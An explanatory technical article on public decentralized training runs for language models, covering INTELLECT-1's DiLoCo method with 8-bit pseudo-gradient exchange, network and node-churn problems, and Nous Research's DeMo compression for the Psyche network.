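# Public decentralized training runs: INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2, Nous Psyche and their successors

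## What it means to train a model over the internet

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies normally train one in a *centralized run*, which uses a single cluster of chips, typically thousands in one data center with fast dedicated links between them. A *decentralized run* instead uses machines in many places, with several owners, linked only by ordinary connections to the public internet. Each participating machine is a *node*, often a server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Since late 2024, Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research have trained models of roughly 8 to 72 billion parameters this way and published their methods.

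The developers want to pool hardware that none of them could afford alone, so that people outside the largest companies can build large models. Policy researchers follow this work because of its implications for regulation. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that large data centers are easy to detect and belong to few companies, which makes them a convenient place for governments to apply rules. Training that doesn't need such data centers would weaken governments' ability to regulate this way. The method's limits depend first on how much data the machines have to exchange, which follows from how training works.

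### Weights, gradients and data parallelism

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a loss, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token that actually followed.

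To lower the loss, the software computes a gradient. This is a list with one number for every weight, showing which way and how strongly the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An update rule called the optimizer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, completing one step. Each step uses a large batch of text, often millions of tokens, because the gradient from one sentence may push the weights in a different direction than the gradient from the next.

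The cost of all this is easy to estimate. Each step has a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which produces the gradient. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice that. Together they give the standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

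Training compute is commonly estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. Prime Intellect's first run, INTELLECT-1, trained 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, so *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts it at 6 × 10²² FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the rule counts only the parameters that the token passes through. The rule fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored answers and much of the compute goes into generating them.

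No single machine could do this much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers divide it among many. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each node holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The nodes then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every node with the average of all the gradients, and each node applies the same update to its copy. If the shares are equal, this average is the gradient of the whole batch, so the result is the same as if one machine had done all the work, apart from rounding.

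That equality holds only while all the copies are identical, which is why nodes normally exchange gradients at every step. A node that skips an exchange updates its copy using only its own share of the text. Its weights then drift away from the others', and its next gradient is computed on a slightly different model. Averaging such gradients may still work well enough, but it is a different procedure and is not guaranteed to give the same result.

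Even in a data center, training in lockstep means that one slow or broken device holds up all the others, because no step can finish until every participant has finished. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the report on Pluralis Research's run, cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, a centralized run on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta controlled the hardware and could restart from a saved copy each time.

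### The bandwidth problem

A gradient has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. In the usual form of all-reduce, the nodes pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, which moves roughly twice the gradient's size over each node's link. At 32 bits per number, each node therefore has to move about 64 bits per parameter at every step.

Data centers have the links for it. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give a figure of up to 3.2 terabits per second between nodes in a data center. Between their own nodes they had 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, which is 800 to 6,400 times less. Home connections are slower again: Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed. At 64 bits per parameter, one exchange would take about this long:

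| Link | Speed | 10 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between nodes in a data center | 3.2 Tb/s | 0.2 seconds | 13 seconds |
| INTELLECT-1, fast end | 4 Gb/s | 2.7 minutes | 3 hours |
| INTELLECT-1, slow end | 0.5 Gb/s | 21 minutes | 24 hours |
| Home upload | 60 Mb/s | 3 hours | 8 days |

(A real data center does better than 13 seconds on the larger model, because it splits the model over many nodes and each link carries only a part.)

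The middle rows show the conditions INTELLECT-1 faced. Its nodes took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps, or 23 seconds per step. If they had exchanged full gradients after every step, they would have waited between 2.7 and 21 minutes each time, leaving the GPUs idle for 87% to 98% of the run.

Epoch AI gives the full calculation for the bottom right-hand corner. The 671-billion-parameter model is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes batches of 63 million tokens, so training takes about 235,000 updates. Each update requires sending 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days at 60 megabits per second. All 235,000 updates would therefore take roughly 5,000 years.

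No home computer could hold a model of that size, and the calculation leaves out the time spent computing. It also probably undercounts the updates slightly, because it assumes batches of 63 million tokens, which was DeepSeek's largest batch size according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. These simplifications don't matter much when the answer is 5,000 years. It is perhaps more useful to work out how large a model could be if an exchange over a home connection may take at most ten minutes. The limit is about 600 million parameters.

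Recruiting more volunteers does not help. Extra nodes shorten the computing, because each one takes a smaller share of the batch, but every node still has to send and receive a full gradient. A comparison of the two times makes this clearer. Communication takes a certain number of bits per parameter, and computation takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so when one is divided by the other the parameter count cancels:

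communication time ÷ computing time ≈ (bits per parameter × node speed) ÷ (6 × tokens per node between exchanges × link speed)

Here node speed is in FLOP per second and link speed is in bits per second. Faster GPUs make the ratio worse, and so does spreading a batch over more nodes, as developers tend to do when models grow. A developer who cannot get faster links can increase the number of tokens between exchanges, as INTELLECT-1 mainly did, or cut the bits sent at every step, as Nous Research's Psyche network did.

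Training over the internet brings problems besides limited bandwidth. Avraham and colleagues list delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds (compared with a few millionths of a second in a data center), GPUs of unequal speed, and owners who switch their machines off without warning. Standard training software fixes its list of participants at the start, so a single departure mid-exchange aborts the whole job. Restarting from a saved copy helps little when someone leaves every few minutes. Epoch AI treats unreliable machines as an engineering problem and considers bandwidth the more important obstacle. The two views are compatible, since Avraham and colleagues say that existing software cannot cope with these conditions, and they wrote new software that could.

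### Four questions behind the word "decentralized"

"Decentralized" can refer to four separate things about a training run: where the machines are, who owns them, who may join, and who coordinates the work. A run can be decentralized in some of these ways and centralized in others.

The location of the hardware is the easiest thing to establish about a run. Training over the internet doesn't have to take place in people's homes. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Pluralis Research's run, Pluralis-8B, was much closer to the popular idea of training on home computers, with 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs.

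In both cases, the machines had many different owners. Thirty independent contributors supplied INTELLECT-1's machines, including companies such as Hugging Face and individuals known only by their usernames. The run still wasn't open to everyone, because Prime Intellect approved the contributors. This makes it a *whitelisted* run, whereas a *permissionless* run admits anyone who meets its technical rules.

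The rules for joining a run can be demanding. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissionless run by Covenant AI in which each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are data-center chips. In practice, this excluded hobbyists with a gaming computer. A validator scored the updates that participants submitted and chose which ones would enter the model, so joining did not guarantee influence. Other runs open only part of the work to outsiders. In Prime Intellect's second run, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outsiders could generate rollouts, the answers from which a model learns during reinforcement learning, but only trusted central nodes computed the weight updates.

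The word "decentralized" is most misleading when applied to coordination. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can be centralized. In algorithmic centralization, the copies of the model synchronize through a single server. In operational centralization, an organization decides what each GPU should do and monitors it. INTELLECT-2 had a central orchestrator that invited nodes and assigned tasks. Pluralis-8B had no single process driving the training, but one component, the Authorizer, admitted every node and assigned it a place. Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (in this case Solana). Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes this as coordination with no human intermediary, although Nous Research still chose the model and the training data.

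Covenant AI later left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted its run. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder said the company was leaving because Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's co-founders, had been asserting personal authority over its part of the network. This is only one side's account, but the dispute suggests that open admission does not automatically mean shared control.

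Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as training on community-provided hardware "without a central coordinating entity", and give INTELLECT-1 as their example. They also concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized. Read strictly, then, no run met their definition when they wrote in 2025, and it is not clear that any later run has. It seems better to use "decentralized" only for the location and ownership of the hardware, and to state separately for each run who could join and who was in charge.

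When a company trains a model across several of its own large data centers, the run differs from a centralized one only in location. The company is still the sole owner and coordinator, admits nobody else, and can lay dedicated fiber instead of relying on the public internet. Epoch AI also calls this "decentralized" in its article on power, Kryś and colleagues call it "distributed", and the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) calls it "organizational" as opposed to "community-driven" decentralization.

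### The runs

Most of the evidence comes from five public runs. Lidin and colleagues class both INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience as whitelisted. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche as starting with a "permissioned testnet", a trial network for approved participants.

| Run | Developer | Date | Parameters | Kind of training | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | October 10 to November 22, 2024 | 10 billion | Pretraining | Whitelisted |
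| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Report May 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | Permissionless for rollouts; trusted nodes for weight updates |
| Consilience | Nous Research | Began 2025 | 40 billion | Pretraining | Whitelisted |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Report March 2026 | 72 billion | Pretraining | Permissionless; a validator selected updates |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | Report July 2026 | 8.6 billion | Pretraining | Permissionless, through the Authorizer |

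## How INTELLECT-1 was pretrained with rare synchronization

Exchanging full gradients after every 23-second step would have left INTELLECT-1's GPUs idle for most of the run. Prime Intellect dealt with this mainly by having each node train alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, before the nodes merged their results. It also cut each exchange to a quarter of its size by sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Together, the two measures reduced traffic 400-fold.

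### The DiLoCo algorithm

The merging method, Distributed Low-Communication (DiLoCo), came from Google DeepMind. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) set out to train one model on several "islands" of chips, with fast links inside each island and poor ones between them. DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging, which other researchers had developed to train a model on many phones without collecting the phones' data.

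DiLoCo uses two optimizers. An inner optimizer updates each node's copy of the model at every step, as in ordinary training. An outer optimizer updates the shared model once per round. In the formulas below, θ stands for the model's weights, t for the round number and k for the number of nodes.

1. Every node starts the round with the same weights, θ(t−1).
2. Each node takes H inner steps on its own share of the text and sends nothing to the others. Node i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ(t).
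3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its *pseudo-gradient*: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. An all-reduce gives every node the average: Δ(t) = (Δ₁(t) + … + Δₖ(t)) ÷ k.
5. The outer optimizer updates the old weights with this average, in two lines:
 v(t) = 0.9 × v(t−1) + Δ(t)
 θ(t) = θ(t−1) − 0.7 × (Δ(t) + 0.9 × v(t))

The pseudo-gradient gets its name because the outer optimizer treats it like a gradient. It adds up the changes from H steps, whereas a true gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The list v is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients that fades by 10% each round. Combining momentum with the newest change in this way is called Nesterov momentum. The factor 0.7 is the outer learning rate.

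Suppose one weight starts at 1.000, and in the first round two nodes move it to 0.990 and 0.970. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.010 and 0.030, which average 0.020. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.980. The outer optimizer instead subtracts 0.7 × (0.020 + 0.018), or about 0.027, so the weight lands at 0.973, beyond the average. If the nodes kept moving the weight by the same amount in the same direction, momentum would build up until each outer step was seven times their average change. If they moved it back and forth, the changes would largely cancel.

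With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, step 5 just averages the weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly, as did Adam, a popular optimizer that was unstable in the outer role. Nesterov momentum worked best, and its learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9 were robust enough for Prime Intellect to reuse them unchanged. Douillard and colleagues suspect that Nesterov's correction helps because each pseudo-gradient spans hundreds of steps.

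The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each step. Each node keeps its own averages. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronizing them, but this tripled the data sent without a significant improvement. A later variant, *MuLoCo*, replaces AdamW with Muon, an optimizer whose updates are more consistent across nodes, and it trains better models.

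In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and merged their updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for an ordinary data-parallel run that used the same compute but communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The result was encouraging for Prime Intellect, but INTELLECT-1 would be 25 times larger than the largest model in the paper, which had 400 million parameters.

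### Why 100 inner steps

A longer round reduces traffic further but gives the copies more time to drift apart. Douillard and colleagues tried six values of H between 50 and 2,000 steps and settled on 500. Merging more often produced better models, but there was little further gain below 500 steps. Perplexity at 1,000 steps was only 2.9% worse than at 50.

Prime Intellect's first attempt to use the method on a larger model gave a less favorable result. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes and compared it with an ordinary data-parallel run that used the same compute:

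| Merging | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Every step (ordinary data parallelism) | 10.52 |
| Every 125 steps | 10.76 |
| Every 500 steps | 11.14 |

They attributed this to the larger batch. Each step processed four times as much text as in their experiments with a smaller model, so a 500-step round also covered four times as much. The 125-step run, which had the same number of tokens per round as the earlier 500-step runs, came much closer to the ordinary run.

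For INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues chose to synchronize every 100 steps, an interval they call conservative but don't derive. Each node processed 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 105 million tokens between synchronizations. In the original DiLoCo experiments, which had made 500 steps look safe, each worker processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 262 million tokens between synchronizations. INTELLECT-1's nodes therefore synchronized 2.5 times as often per token.

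With 500 steps, a round would have lasted more than three hours, and the time spent on exchanges would have been almost negligible. Prime Intellect accepted more time on exchanges for a better chance of a good model. This seems sensible given the results at 1.1 billion parameters, especially since nobody had tried the method at 10 billion.

### Sending 8-bit numbers

The other part of the saving came from quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. A pseudo-gradient consists of 32-bit numbers, one for each weight. Before sending them, the software did the following for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer):

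1. It computed the mean and the standard deviation of the values.
2. It took the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above and cut off anything outside.
3. It divided this range into 256 equal buckets, each about a twentieth of a standard deviation wide.
4. It replaced each value with the number of its bucket, which fits in 8 bits. On arrival, the receiving node replaced the bucket number with the average of the values in that bucket.

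The fixed range limits the effect of outliers. If the buckets had to cover the most extreme value in the tensor, a single outlier could widen all of them, and the ordinary values would lose most of their precision.

Rounding the nodes' contributions before adding them generally gives a different result from rounding their sum. PRIME, Prime Intellect's training software, therefore used 8-bit values only to send data between nodes. A node that received a piece converted it back to 32 bits, added its own values in full precision, and converted the sum to 8 bits again before passing it on. Each hop still introduced a rounding error through this last conversion, but adding in full precision avoided any further error.

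Converting values to 8 bits could have become a bottleneck, because a node sending 4 gigabits per second sends 500 million of these values every second. The standard routines in PyTorch, the programming library PRIME runs on, were too slow, so the developers wrote their own in C++ and made the conversion more than 60 times faster. The software also converted one piece while sending another.

It is less certain that the rounding was harmless. Quantizing a model's weights during training is known to cause damage at scale as outliers build up. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that pseudo-gradients are more robust because they record only the change between two states of the model. Some evidence supports this. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, the post that launched the run, reports that 8-bit pseudo-gradients had no effect on the loss in earlier experiments. In a cruder test on the 150-million-parameter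 model, Douillard and colleagues discarded half the values in each pseudo-gradient, and perplexity rose by only 0.4%. But nobody trained a second INTELLECT-1 with 32-bit exchanges for comparison. The evidence at 10 billion parameters is that the run converged stably, which rules out serious damage but not a small loss of quality.

The nodes communicated one hundredth as often and sent a quarter as much data each time, which gives the reported 400-fold reduction. Prime Intellect's figure of "up to 2000x" comes from the same calculation with 500 steps between synchronizations instead of 100. Both figures are relative to sending 32-bit gradients at every step. Compared with sending 16-bit gradients, the 400-fold reduction would be 200-fold.

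### The traffic in numbers

The nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients with a ring all-reduce. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure as implemented in software that Prime Intellect wrote after INTELLECT-1. With N nodes, the software cuts the list of values into N slices. Each node sends a slice to the next node in the ring, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After N − 1 hops, every node holds the complete sum of one slice. The completed slices then travel around the ring for another N − 1 hops until every node has all of them.

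Each node therefore sends 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the size of the list, or roughly twice its size. Keiblinger and colleagues found that when 18 servers averaged 1.07 gigabytes, each sent 2.03 gigabytes, which matches the formula.

INTELLECT-1's pseudo-gradient had 10 billion values of one byte each, so a node had to send about 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, per round. The table compares this with 32-bit gradients at every step:

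| Over 100 steps (38 minutes of computing) | 32-bit gradients at every step | 8-bit pseudo-gradients once |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each node | 8,000 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes |
| Time at 4 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds |
| Time at 0.5 Gb/s | 36 hours | 320 seconds |

In practice the exchanges took longer. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the median was 103 seconds when all nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds with nodes in the United States and Europe, and 469 seconds once Asia was included. At 469 seconds, the nodes sent only about a third of a gigabit per second, below the range the developers gave for their links. Some global exchanges took twice the median.

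At launch, Prime Intellect forecast that each exchange would take less than a minute, which would have required every link in the ring to run at about 2.7 gigabits per second or more. The GPUs sat idle during exchanges, so nodes in the global configuration spent 83% of their time computing rather than the forecast 98%. The successor library can avoid this wait by letting nodes start the next round while the exchange runs in the background, but nodes then apply each merged update one round late.

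### How PRIME organized the nodes

DiLoCo specifies only what happens between nodes. Inside each node, eight GPUs had to share the work because the model was too large for one GPU. At 32 bits per number, the weights, the gradient and AdamW's two averages take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 160 gigabytes in total, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. PRIME used a standard technique called fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU permanently stores only an eighth of this data and fetches the rest from the other GPUs, layer by layer, when needed. The links inside a server are fast enough for the constant communication this requires.

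The outer optimizer needs memory too, for the old weights, the pseudo-gradient and the momentum. PRIME kept these in ordinary memory and ran the outer step on the server's CPU. A CPU is much slower than a GPU at this kind of arithmetic, but the outer step ran only once every 38 minutes and took 5 to 10 seconds.

Sharding also helped with the exchange between nodes. Each GPU needed to average its eighth of the pseudo-gradient only with the GPUs that held the same eighth on other nodes, so the nodes could run eight smaller all-reduces over separate connections. On some nodes this made transfers up to eight times faster. Keiblinger and colleagues explain that several connections can be faster than one on the public internet because a single long-distance connection rarely reaches the full speed of the link, and because many routers divide their capacity equally among connections, so a user with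 eight gets a larger share.

The order of the nodes in the ring mattered as well. All the data has to pass over every link, so the slowest link sets the pace. PRIME measured the bandwidth between nodes continuously in the background and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible:

best ring = the ring C that maximizes the minimum of w(u, v) over all links (u, v) in C

where w(u, v) is the bandwidth from node u to node v. This is a version of the traveling salesman problem, the search for the best round trip through a set of cities. With 14 nodes there are about 6 billion possible rings. A good order avoids needless ocean crossings. Two nodes in America and two in Europe need only two crossings if neighbors stand next to each other in the ring, but four if the continents alternate. No order can avoid crossings altogether, which helps explain why exchanges slowed down so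 much when nodes outside the United States took part.

### The run, and how nodes came and went

Prime Intellect started the run on October 10, 2024 with four nodes and expanded to as many as 14, each with eight H100s, for a peak of 112 GPUs. The nodes were spread over five countries on three continents. The run ended on November 22, after 42 days and 1 trillion tokens. Some of the 30 contributors supplied a lot of compute. Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024) report in *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* that Arcee AI contributed 8,200 GPU-hours, about what one node would supply running for all 42 days.

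INTELLECT-1 uses the conventional design of Meta's Llama 3 8B but has more layers (42), which bring it to 10.2 billion parameters. Its training text was 55% educational web pages, and the rest was computer code, other web text and mathematics.

Prime Intellect didn't know how much computing time people would contribute, so it kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and lowered it only in the last 20% of training. This let it decide later when to stop, whereas developers who lower the rate gradually over the whole run, as is often done, have to fix its length in advance. In the last 20%, Prime Intellect also raised the share of educational web pages to 80%, halved the share of code and dropped the mathematics, because the loss on code was already much lower than on ordinary text.

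Nodes could join or leave during the run because each held a complete copy of the model, so no part of it was lost when a node left. An all-reduce also works with any number of participants. Standard training software uses a fixed list of participants, so PRIME kept a fixed group for the GPUs inside each node and a global group that could grow and shrink.

Each node sent a "heartbeat" to a central store every two seconds, and the software removed any node that was silent for six seconds. A node leaving on purpose sent a "deathrattle" message so that the others wouldn't have to wait, and a crashing node tried to do the same. If a node disappeared during an all-reduce, the remaining nodes retried the operation without it.

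Newcomers were more trouble. A new node first had to download the current weights and optimizer state from one of the others. Prime Intellect had two ways of handling this:

- In a *non-blocking* join, the other nodes keep training during the download. The newcomer sits out the inner steps and enters at the next merge with a pseudo-gradient of zero.
- In a *blocking* join, all nodes stop and wait until the download is complete.

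The launch post described non-blocking joins, which waste less computing time because the other nodes keep training while a new node downloads the checkpoint. This method did not destabilize the run, but the new nodes' loss rose slightly in their first steps. Downloads took 30 to 60 minutes and new nodes arrived only every few days, so Jaghouar and colleagues decided that pausing training for each download was acceptable and switched to blocking joins.

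Download times may have been another reason for blocking joins. According to the launch post, a newcomer had to finish its download between two merges, or its copy would be out of date. Merges were about 40 minutes apart, so many downloads would not have finished in time. Blocking joins were reasonable for 14 nodes that stayed for days or weeks, but they would not work with volunteers who come and go every few minutes, because the nodes would spend most of their time waiting.

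### What went wrong

In the first few days, fast connections between nodes began to slow down suddenly for no apparent reason. PRIME measured the links to find the best ring order, but an order that was good when it measured them could be bad by the time the nodes used it. A departing node caused a similar problem, because its two neighbors then had to connect directly over a link that might be slow.

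The virtual private network (VPN) was another weak point. Gloo, the library that handled communication between nodes, is designed for machines on the same private network, so Prime Intellect used a commercial VPN, Tailscale, to make servers around the world appear to be on one. At launch, it presented the VPN as an improvement because some providers had poor or unstable public connections. Tailscale was sometimes faster than the ordinary internet and sometimes noticeably slower, and Jaghouar and colleagues eventually concluded that it was a bottleneck, especially between continents. Keiblinger and colleagues add that the setup required "heavy manual intervention" whenever someone joined.

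Because each of the eight parallel all-reduces tracked which nodes were present and detected failures separately, a failure that affected only some of them could leave GPUs in the same server with different lists of participants. Some GPUs would then time out and retry while others were still waiting, and the mismatch could spread to the rest of the system. Jaghouar and colleagues set the time limits by trial and error and describe the problem as unsolved.

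The most serious incident occurred when four of 12 nodes dropped out at once. Training became unstable, and Prime Intellect went back to a saved checkpoint. This is somewhat surprising given the original DiLoCo experiments, in which randomly discarding half of all pseudo-gradients raised perplexity by only 2.1%. Douillard and colleagues also cut the number of workers from eight to four halfway through a run, and the model ended up about as good as one trained with four workers first and eight later.

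Jaghouar and colleagues don't explain the difference. Larger models may be more sensitive to a sudden drop in the amount of text used for each update. The software could also have been the cause, since removing a worker in an orderly experiment is easier than recovering from four failures at once. It is hard to tell from one incident. The researchers consider it rare to lose so many workers at once, which is plausible for servers in professional data centers but less so for home computers.

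Prime Intellect responded by replacing Gloo and the VPN with its own library, PCCL, which works over public internet addresses. Keiblinger and colleagues report that their earlier attempts failed because letting nodes join at any moment created more possible situations than the developers could handle. In PCCL, a master process coordinates every change, and nodes may join only at fixed points and after a vote by the existing members. If a node fails during an all-reduce, the library cancels the operation and restores the data so that the remaining nodes can retry. The developers tested PCCL in runs of about eight hours, starting and killing nodes every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

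PCCL is also faster, mostly because it can run many all-reduces at once. On 18 Google Cloud servers in North America and Europe, it averaged 8.6 gigabytes of data in about 11 seconds using 128 parallel operations. At that rate, INTELLECT-1's exchange would take 13 seconds. But INTELLECT-1's contributors probably had much worse connections than Google's, so they would not have reached this speed. With single operations, PCCL beat Gloo by only 4% to 14% on the same servers. Gloo ran without a VPN in that test, so the result excludes any advantage PCCL gains by not needing one.

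### Post-training with a larger model's outputs

Pretraining produced a *base model*, which continues a text but is not trained to follow instructions. Prime Intellect and Arcee AI then turned it into a chat model, INTELLECT-1-Instruct. They first did 16 runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. The best of these runs used 2.4 billion tokens, compared with one trillion in pretraining. They then did eight runs of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one that people prefer. Finally, they combined the weights of different versions in 16 merges.

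The developers also trained INTELLECT-1 to imitate Llama-3.1-405B, a model 40 times its size that Meta had trained in a centralized run. In this technique, called distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, which shows only the token that actually came next. INTELLECT-1 could imitate them directly because it divides text into the same tokens as the Llama 3 models.

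Post-training helped considerably, raising the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, from 8% to 39%. Atkins and colleagues were "blown away" by the improvement. To explain it, they describe current optimization methods, especially DiLoCo, as chaotic and say that merging and distillation have "healing effects". This would imply that DiLoCo had left some repairable damage in the base model. But fine-tuning on good examples often improves a base model a great deal anyway. Testing their explanation would require giving the same post-training to a similar model from a centralized run and checking whether it improved less, and they report no such comparison.

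Part of the chat model's ability comes from a model trained in one of the largest centralized runs of its time, so the base model is better evidence of what training over the internet achieved.

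## How Nous Research's Psyche sent small updates at every step

INTELLECT-1's nodes saved bandwidth by exchanging updates only every 100 steps. Nodes on Nous Research's Psyche network exchange updates after every step, so their copies of the model have little time to drift apart. Each message contains only a small part of what the node computed, so each node has to choose what to leave out. The amount each node must download also grows with the number of participants.

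### How DeMo compresses an update

The compression method is called DeMo, short for decoupled momentum optimization. Momentum is the running total of past updates that DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses. In ordinary data-parallel training with momentum, the nodes average their gradients first, so all of them have the same momentum. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, instead let each node build up its own momentum and send only the largest parts of it. One step works like this:

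1. Node i computes a gradient Gᵢ on its share of the batch and adds it to its own momentum: Mᵢ = β × Mᵢ + Gᵢ. Peng and colleagues mostly set β to 0.999, so old gradients fade by 0.1% per step.
2. The node cuts each matrix of momentum values into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the block as a sum of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, with one number (a coefficient) for the strength of each pattern. Nothing is lost yet, because the inverse transform restores the block exactly.
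4. In each block, the node picks the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and sends them, with their positions, to the other nodes. The experiments used values of k from 1 to 32.
5. The node subtracts what it sent from its own momentum. The remainder stays there and keeps accumulating.
6. Every node combines the coefficients from all nodes and applies the inverse transform, which gives one value per weight.
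7. Every node moves each weight up or down by the same small amount, depending only on the sign of that value. It also shrinks each weight slightly, as AdamW does.

Because of step 5, the compression delays much of the information instead of discarding it. Suppose one coefficient grows by 1 at every step, and only coefficients above 10 reach the top k. The node sends nothing for that coefficient for ten steps, then sends the accumulated change at once. Engineers call this error feedback. It usually requires an extra list with one number per model parameter, but DeMo stores the unsent remainder in the momentum, which it needs anyway.

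When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, training got worse, because the largest coefficients change slowly and the nodes kept sending the same ones. Subtracting only 20% of what a node had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

Nous Research explains DeMo by analogy to JPEG, which compresses photographs with the same transform as step 3, but the analogy doesn't explain why DeMo works. A few slow waves capture most of a photograph because photographs mostly change gradually from pixel to pixel. There is no particular reason for neighboring weights in a matrix to resemble each other, and Peng and colleagues found that random patterns worked about as well as waves. They chose the cosine transform because it takes less computation.

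Sending coefficients for either kind of pattern worked better than sending the largest momentum values directly. The proposed explanation is that sending 16 raw values would change only 16 of the 4,096 weights in a block, while 16 coefficients can adjust all of them because each wave pattern covers the whole block.

### The experiments behind DeMo

Peng and colleagues trained models of 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers) on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s. They compared DeMo with ordinary data parallelism using AdamW. These are some of the results for the larger model, with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science:

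| Method | Sent per GPU at each step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full gradients | 2,417 MB | 43% | 51% | 68% |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 47% | 53% | 70% |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 41% | 52% | 69% |

With k = 16, each GPU sent 44 times less data than with AdamW. It sent 256 times fewer numbers, but each coefficient took about 12 bytes because its position had to be sent too, compared with 2 bytes for each value in the full gradient. On the smaller model, k = 8 cut the data 85-fold, again with no loss of accuracy.

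AdamW probably did worse in these runs because its settings weren't the best ones, not because throwing away most of each message improves a model. Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates because searching for the best ones would have taken too much compute. They did search thoroughly in a shorter comparison, on the smaller model with about 6 billion tokens, and DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. DeMo therefore probably loses some quality per step, but the results in the table don't show how much.

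In another comparison at the smaller size, with eight workers, DeMo reached a lower perplexity than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression. This is the most direct evidence for preferring small, frequent messages to large, infrequent ones, although DeMo's own developers ran the comparison and used a model far smaller than those in the public runs.

Peng and colleagues also prove that DeMo converges, but the proof offers limited reassurance. To get their convergence rate, they assume that β shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, but in practice they found that values close to 1 worked best.

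### What the advertised reductions measure

The table counts only what each GPU sends. Each GPU also has to receive the messages from all the others, because different nodes pick different coefficients and the messages are not summed along a ring. With 64 GPUs and k = 16, each GPU receives 63 × 55 MB, or about 3.5 GB, per step. In a ring all-reduce of the full gradient, it would receive about 4.8 GB. Uploads therefore fell 44-fold, but downloads fell by only about a quarter.

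Peng and colleagues acknowledge that downloads grow with the number of workers. They designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers. Each would train normally internally and act as one large worker toward the others. With eight workers, each would download about one-eleventh as much as in a ring all-reduce. DeMo is much less suited to a network of thousands of volunteers.

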